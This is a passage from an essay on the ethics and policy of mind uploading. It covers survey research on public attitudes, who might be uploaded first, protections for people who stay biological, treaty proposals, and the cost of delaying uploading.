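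A good guarantee for holdouts could raise the value of being the only one to stay biological from 1 to, say, 2.5. You would then prefer to stay if everyone else had uploaded, so some people would remain biological. That would also be a hedge against uploads being unconscious. But you would still prefer to upload if everyone else stayed. To prevent that, a government would also have to reduce the advantage of going first, for example by taxing what uploads earn from their extra speed.

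Running one uploaded person would cost $350 million a year by djbinder's estimate. At that price, nobody will lose a job to an upload soon, and AI would probably be cheaper anyway. Economic pressure to upload is therefore most likely if uploading becomes cheap while employers still want human minds for some work, and that may never happen.

### What people think of uploading

Most of the experiments on attitudes to uploading come from a group at the University of Helsinki. In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported four studies of 952 people in total in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* They recruited 268 Americans online, 160 and then 221 visitors to a Finnish public library, and 303 people through Finnish student associations. All of them read a story, adapted from Moravec, in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one. His body collapses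 and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

Science fiction fans approved of uploading more, while people who put a high value on purity approved less. People easily disgusted by sex also approved less in the two studies that measured this. It made no difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether his heart stopped. People who feared death tended to approve more, which Laakasuo and colleagues took as a sign that readers saw uploading as a way to extend life rather than die. They also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. However, they describe high scores on the suicide scale as approval, so the result may be the other way round.

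*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of 1,007 people, gives a better idea of the level of approval. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who believed in no afterlife averaged 4.58, people who were unsure 4.21, and believers 3.91. The average for the whole sample works out at about 4.2, just above the midpoint. About two-thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so approval in most countries might well be lower.

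These studies measured whether people approved of one fictional man's decision. Someone can approve of his decision without wanting to do the same, or wanting everyone to. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would upload themselves. They recruited 128 people to a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters through clips from a television drama and a video game. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. In an earlier survey of 82 people, just over a quarter had said so.

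Thornton and colleagues describe this as growing public favour, but a gap of that size between two such small samples could be due to chance. The second group had also spent an average of 71 minutes on the website, and there was no control group.

The reasons people gave may be more informative. The most popular benefit was being there for loved ones after death, with 165 points, followed by happiness and well-being with 98. This matters for the payoff table, because someone who mainly wants to be with her family wouldn't rank uploading alone as the best outcome. She would stay or leave with them. In a population of people like her, staying would be stable until enough families had left. The greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, ahead of a loss of meaning, hacking and being merely a copy.

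Surveys on related subjects suggest that people care about keeping control. In a Pew survey of 10,260 American adults, six in ten would consider a brain chip if they could turn it on and off (Vanian, 2022). A destructive scan offers no such control. In December 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 British adults about a science fiction future in which humanity has become a single connected mind, with no crime or conflict and no free will. The most common answer, given by 60 per cent, was presumably that this would be worse than the present. Torres expects uploads to end up in such a hive mind, but they could also remain separate people, so the poll is weak evidence of attitudes to uploading in general.

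None of these surveys asked people to rank the four outcomes in the payoff table, so the claim that most people would rather everyone stayed biological is still a guess.

### Who would go first, and who would profit

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whom to upload first. They assume an emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, so they compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". A faithful emulation would probably be far too slow to be superintelligent, but the first uploads would still set precedents for how the law treated later ones.

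Feygin and colleagues propose choosing candidates much as astronauts are chosen. The project would advertise worldwide and give applicants long questionnaires, partly to put off anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the team could see how they really behaved and anyone with doubts had time to withdraw. Candidates would be compassionate volunteers aged 21 to 65. The project would reject people with brain injuries, dementia, various psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. It would also reject its own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Feygin and colleagues would prefer a team of AI safety researchers. They want humanity to choose together, but advise against a popular election.

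They also notice two gaps in ordinary consent. An upload would remember other people's secrets, so they suggest asking the volunteer's family to consent as well. And if the volunteer signs a contract to work on a project, it is unclear whether the upload, which signed nothing, has to honour it.

Such limits may be sensible for a first experiment, but they would be unjust as a general rule for access because they exclude everyone over 65 and everyone with dementia, who have some of the strongest reasons to upload. Feygin and colleagues expect uploading to become an activity for the wealthy and then "a necessity for the masses", and leave open whether everyone should have it. In the payoff table, the first buyers would have the advantage of uploading when others haven't. People who couldn't afford it would be in the position of the last holdout, even though they never declined to upload.

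The first volunteers might also be the wrong people to hold such an advantage. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, predicts approval of uploading. According to the abstract on a repository record listing Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen, this supports the worry that antisocial people might adopt uploading disproportionately. That goes beyond the evidence, since approving of uploading in a story isn't the same as volunteering for it, but the finding is a good reason to screen the first candidates.

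A firm that sold uploading would gain from the pressure in the payoff table, because each customer would make staying behind less attractive to the next. It could advertise with happy uploads, although their testimony would prove nothing. It could also charge little for the scan and a lot for the computing afterwards, as printer companies sell cheap printers and expensive ink. A customer whose brain no longer existed couldn't go back. Torres asks who will own the computers, which customers should want to know before they are scanned.

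Insurers and governments might also gain. Suppose a nursing home costs $100,000 a year and running an upload costs $17,500, as in the most generous estimate of computing needs. An insurer could then save $82,500 a year for each elderly patient who agreed to upload. The patient would need advice from someone not paid by the insurer or the uploading company, and a guarantee that her care would continue if she said no.

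### What the people who decline would need

The Conversation compares biological holdouts with the Amish, whose simple way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. The comparison is encouraging, but the Amish can sell food and furniture to neighbours who need both. Holdouts might have nothing to sell to uploads, so they would need firmer guarantees.

People who decline would need land that nobody could buy from them, because it might be worth more for solar farms to power data centres than for growing wheat. A trust that held the land for the whole community would also stop one generation from selling it. A reserved share of a growing economy could give them an income. If they were only 1% of the population, they would lose every contested vote, so they would need a veto over laws on matters such as farmland, clean air and medicine for biological bodies.

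Protection from faster minds would be harder to write into law. During a ten-day notice period, an upload running at five times human speed would have the equivalent of 50 days to look for flaws in a contract. Longer notice periods, a right to cancel a deal later, and an AI adviser that worked only for the holdouts would all help.

Parents who decline uploading would also be choosing for their children, as Amish parents have done with schooling. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Justice Douglas objected that the court should have heard from the children. A holdout community could reasonably raise its children without uploading them, but it should let them leave when they grow up. Many might leave, and those uploaded by destructive scan couldn't return to their old bodies.

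Annas and colleagues predicted that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent this. Their scenario draws heavily on the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined genetically enriched people and "naturals" becoming separate species, and on the novelist Nancy Kress. But mutual suspicion would be enough to create the fear of a first strike, even if posthumans didn't hate humans. Binding guarantees would therefore be most useful before either side had the power to destroy the other.

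### A treaty against changing the species

To prevent such a division, Annas and colleagues drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo, and would inspect fertility clinics. No country could opt out of individual articles. The drafters aimed to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to use these techniques would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

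The draft wouldn't cover uploading, which involves no pregnancy. But its preamble says that no individual, nation or corporation may engage in "species-altering procedures", and a new article could apply that principle to brain scans. The article would have to distinguish between uploading one dying patient and uploading a whole population, because only the second threatens to end biological humanity.

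Gregory Stock, whom Annas and colleagues cite, argued that such a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would have an economic reason to defect and capture the market. Countries would then face the same incentives as the people in the payoff table. Uploading might be easier to police than cloning, at least at first, because a rogue clinic could try to clone someone in a few rooms, whereas scanning a human brain might need 16,000 microscopes and running the upload would need a data centre. But once a scan existed, its owner could send the file to any country that would run it.

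The United Nations tried to agree a treaty on human cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), a committee voted on 6 November 2003 to suspend work on a French and German proposal until late 2005. The vote was 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions and 17 countries absent. Countries largely agreed that cloning a baby was wrong but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The effort ended in a non-binding resolution. A treaty on uploading could fail in the same way if negotiators tied it to brain implants or to medical research with emulations.

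National laws, medical risks and a lack of demand seem to have been enough to prevent a rush of cloned babies after the failure. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Few people wanted what he was offering, but many more would want uploading if it could save people from dying, which would make a ban much harder to maintain.

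### Slowing down and reflecting

Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level. Then, while people went on with their lives, it would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. Such a period would postpone a full transition, but reversible experiments and a few voluntary uploads could continue.

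The proposal for a long reflection is attractive because experts disagree about whether uploading is survival or death. But someone would have to stop every country and company from acting early, and an authority strong enough to do that for centuries might never give up its power. The reflection also might not end in agreement. Even MacAskill, a proponent, writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a full long reflection is unlikely, and he treats it as an ideal to approximate.

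People who called for pacing AI development in 2026 asked for much less. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Admitting evaluators was the easy part because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. Torres, who trusts none of these companies, had called in July for boycotts, protests and regulation.

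The public may support slowing down AI. A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Slower progress would weaken the argument that people must upload soon to keep their place, though it wouldn't settle whether anyone should upload.

### What waiting would cost

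If uploading could save lives, delaying it would mean preventable deaths. Of the 60 million people who die each year, if 38% would accept an upload, as in Thornton and colleagues' sample, and it would work for 80% of those who did, each year without uploading would mean about 18 million such deaths.

That assumes there are enough computers to run them all. On djbinder's central estimate, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only 2,000 people, so banning the first uploads would result in thousands of deaths a year rather than millions, provided that research and chip production continued. If the ban also slowed research and chip production, it would delay uploading in later years too, and each year of delay could eventually result in nearly 18 million deaths.

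Haste could kill far more people than delay, because a full transition that failed for everybody would kill 8 billion. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay that led to 18 million deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that failure by more than about 0.23 percentage points. The year would have to produce real evidence about consciousness, though. A government could also let dying people upload while healthy people waited, which would avoid many of the deaths from delay without risking everyone's life on the same procedure.

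Preserving the brains of people who die during a delay might save some of them. Gizmodo reports a survey in which neuroscientists gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that a brain could be emulated from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely. If that were right, and everyone who wanted preservation got it in time, about 7 million of the 18 million might still have a chance. Doctors were less hopeful. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* gives median estimates of 20% to 30%, and explains that blood clots can prevent a brain from being preserved well if doctors don't act quickly.

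Most of the harm from a delay would fall on the people who die while others deliberate, and healthy voters could easily outnumber them. A government that banned uploading should therefore at least pay for preservation for anyone who wanted it.
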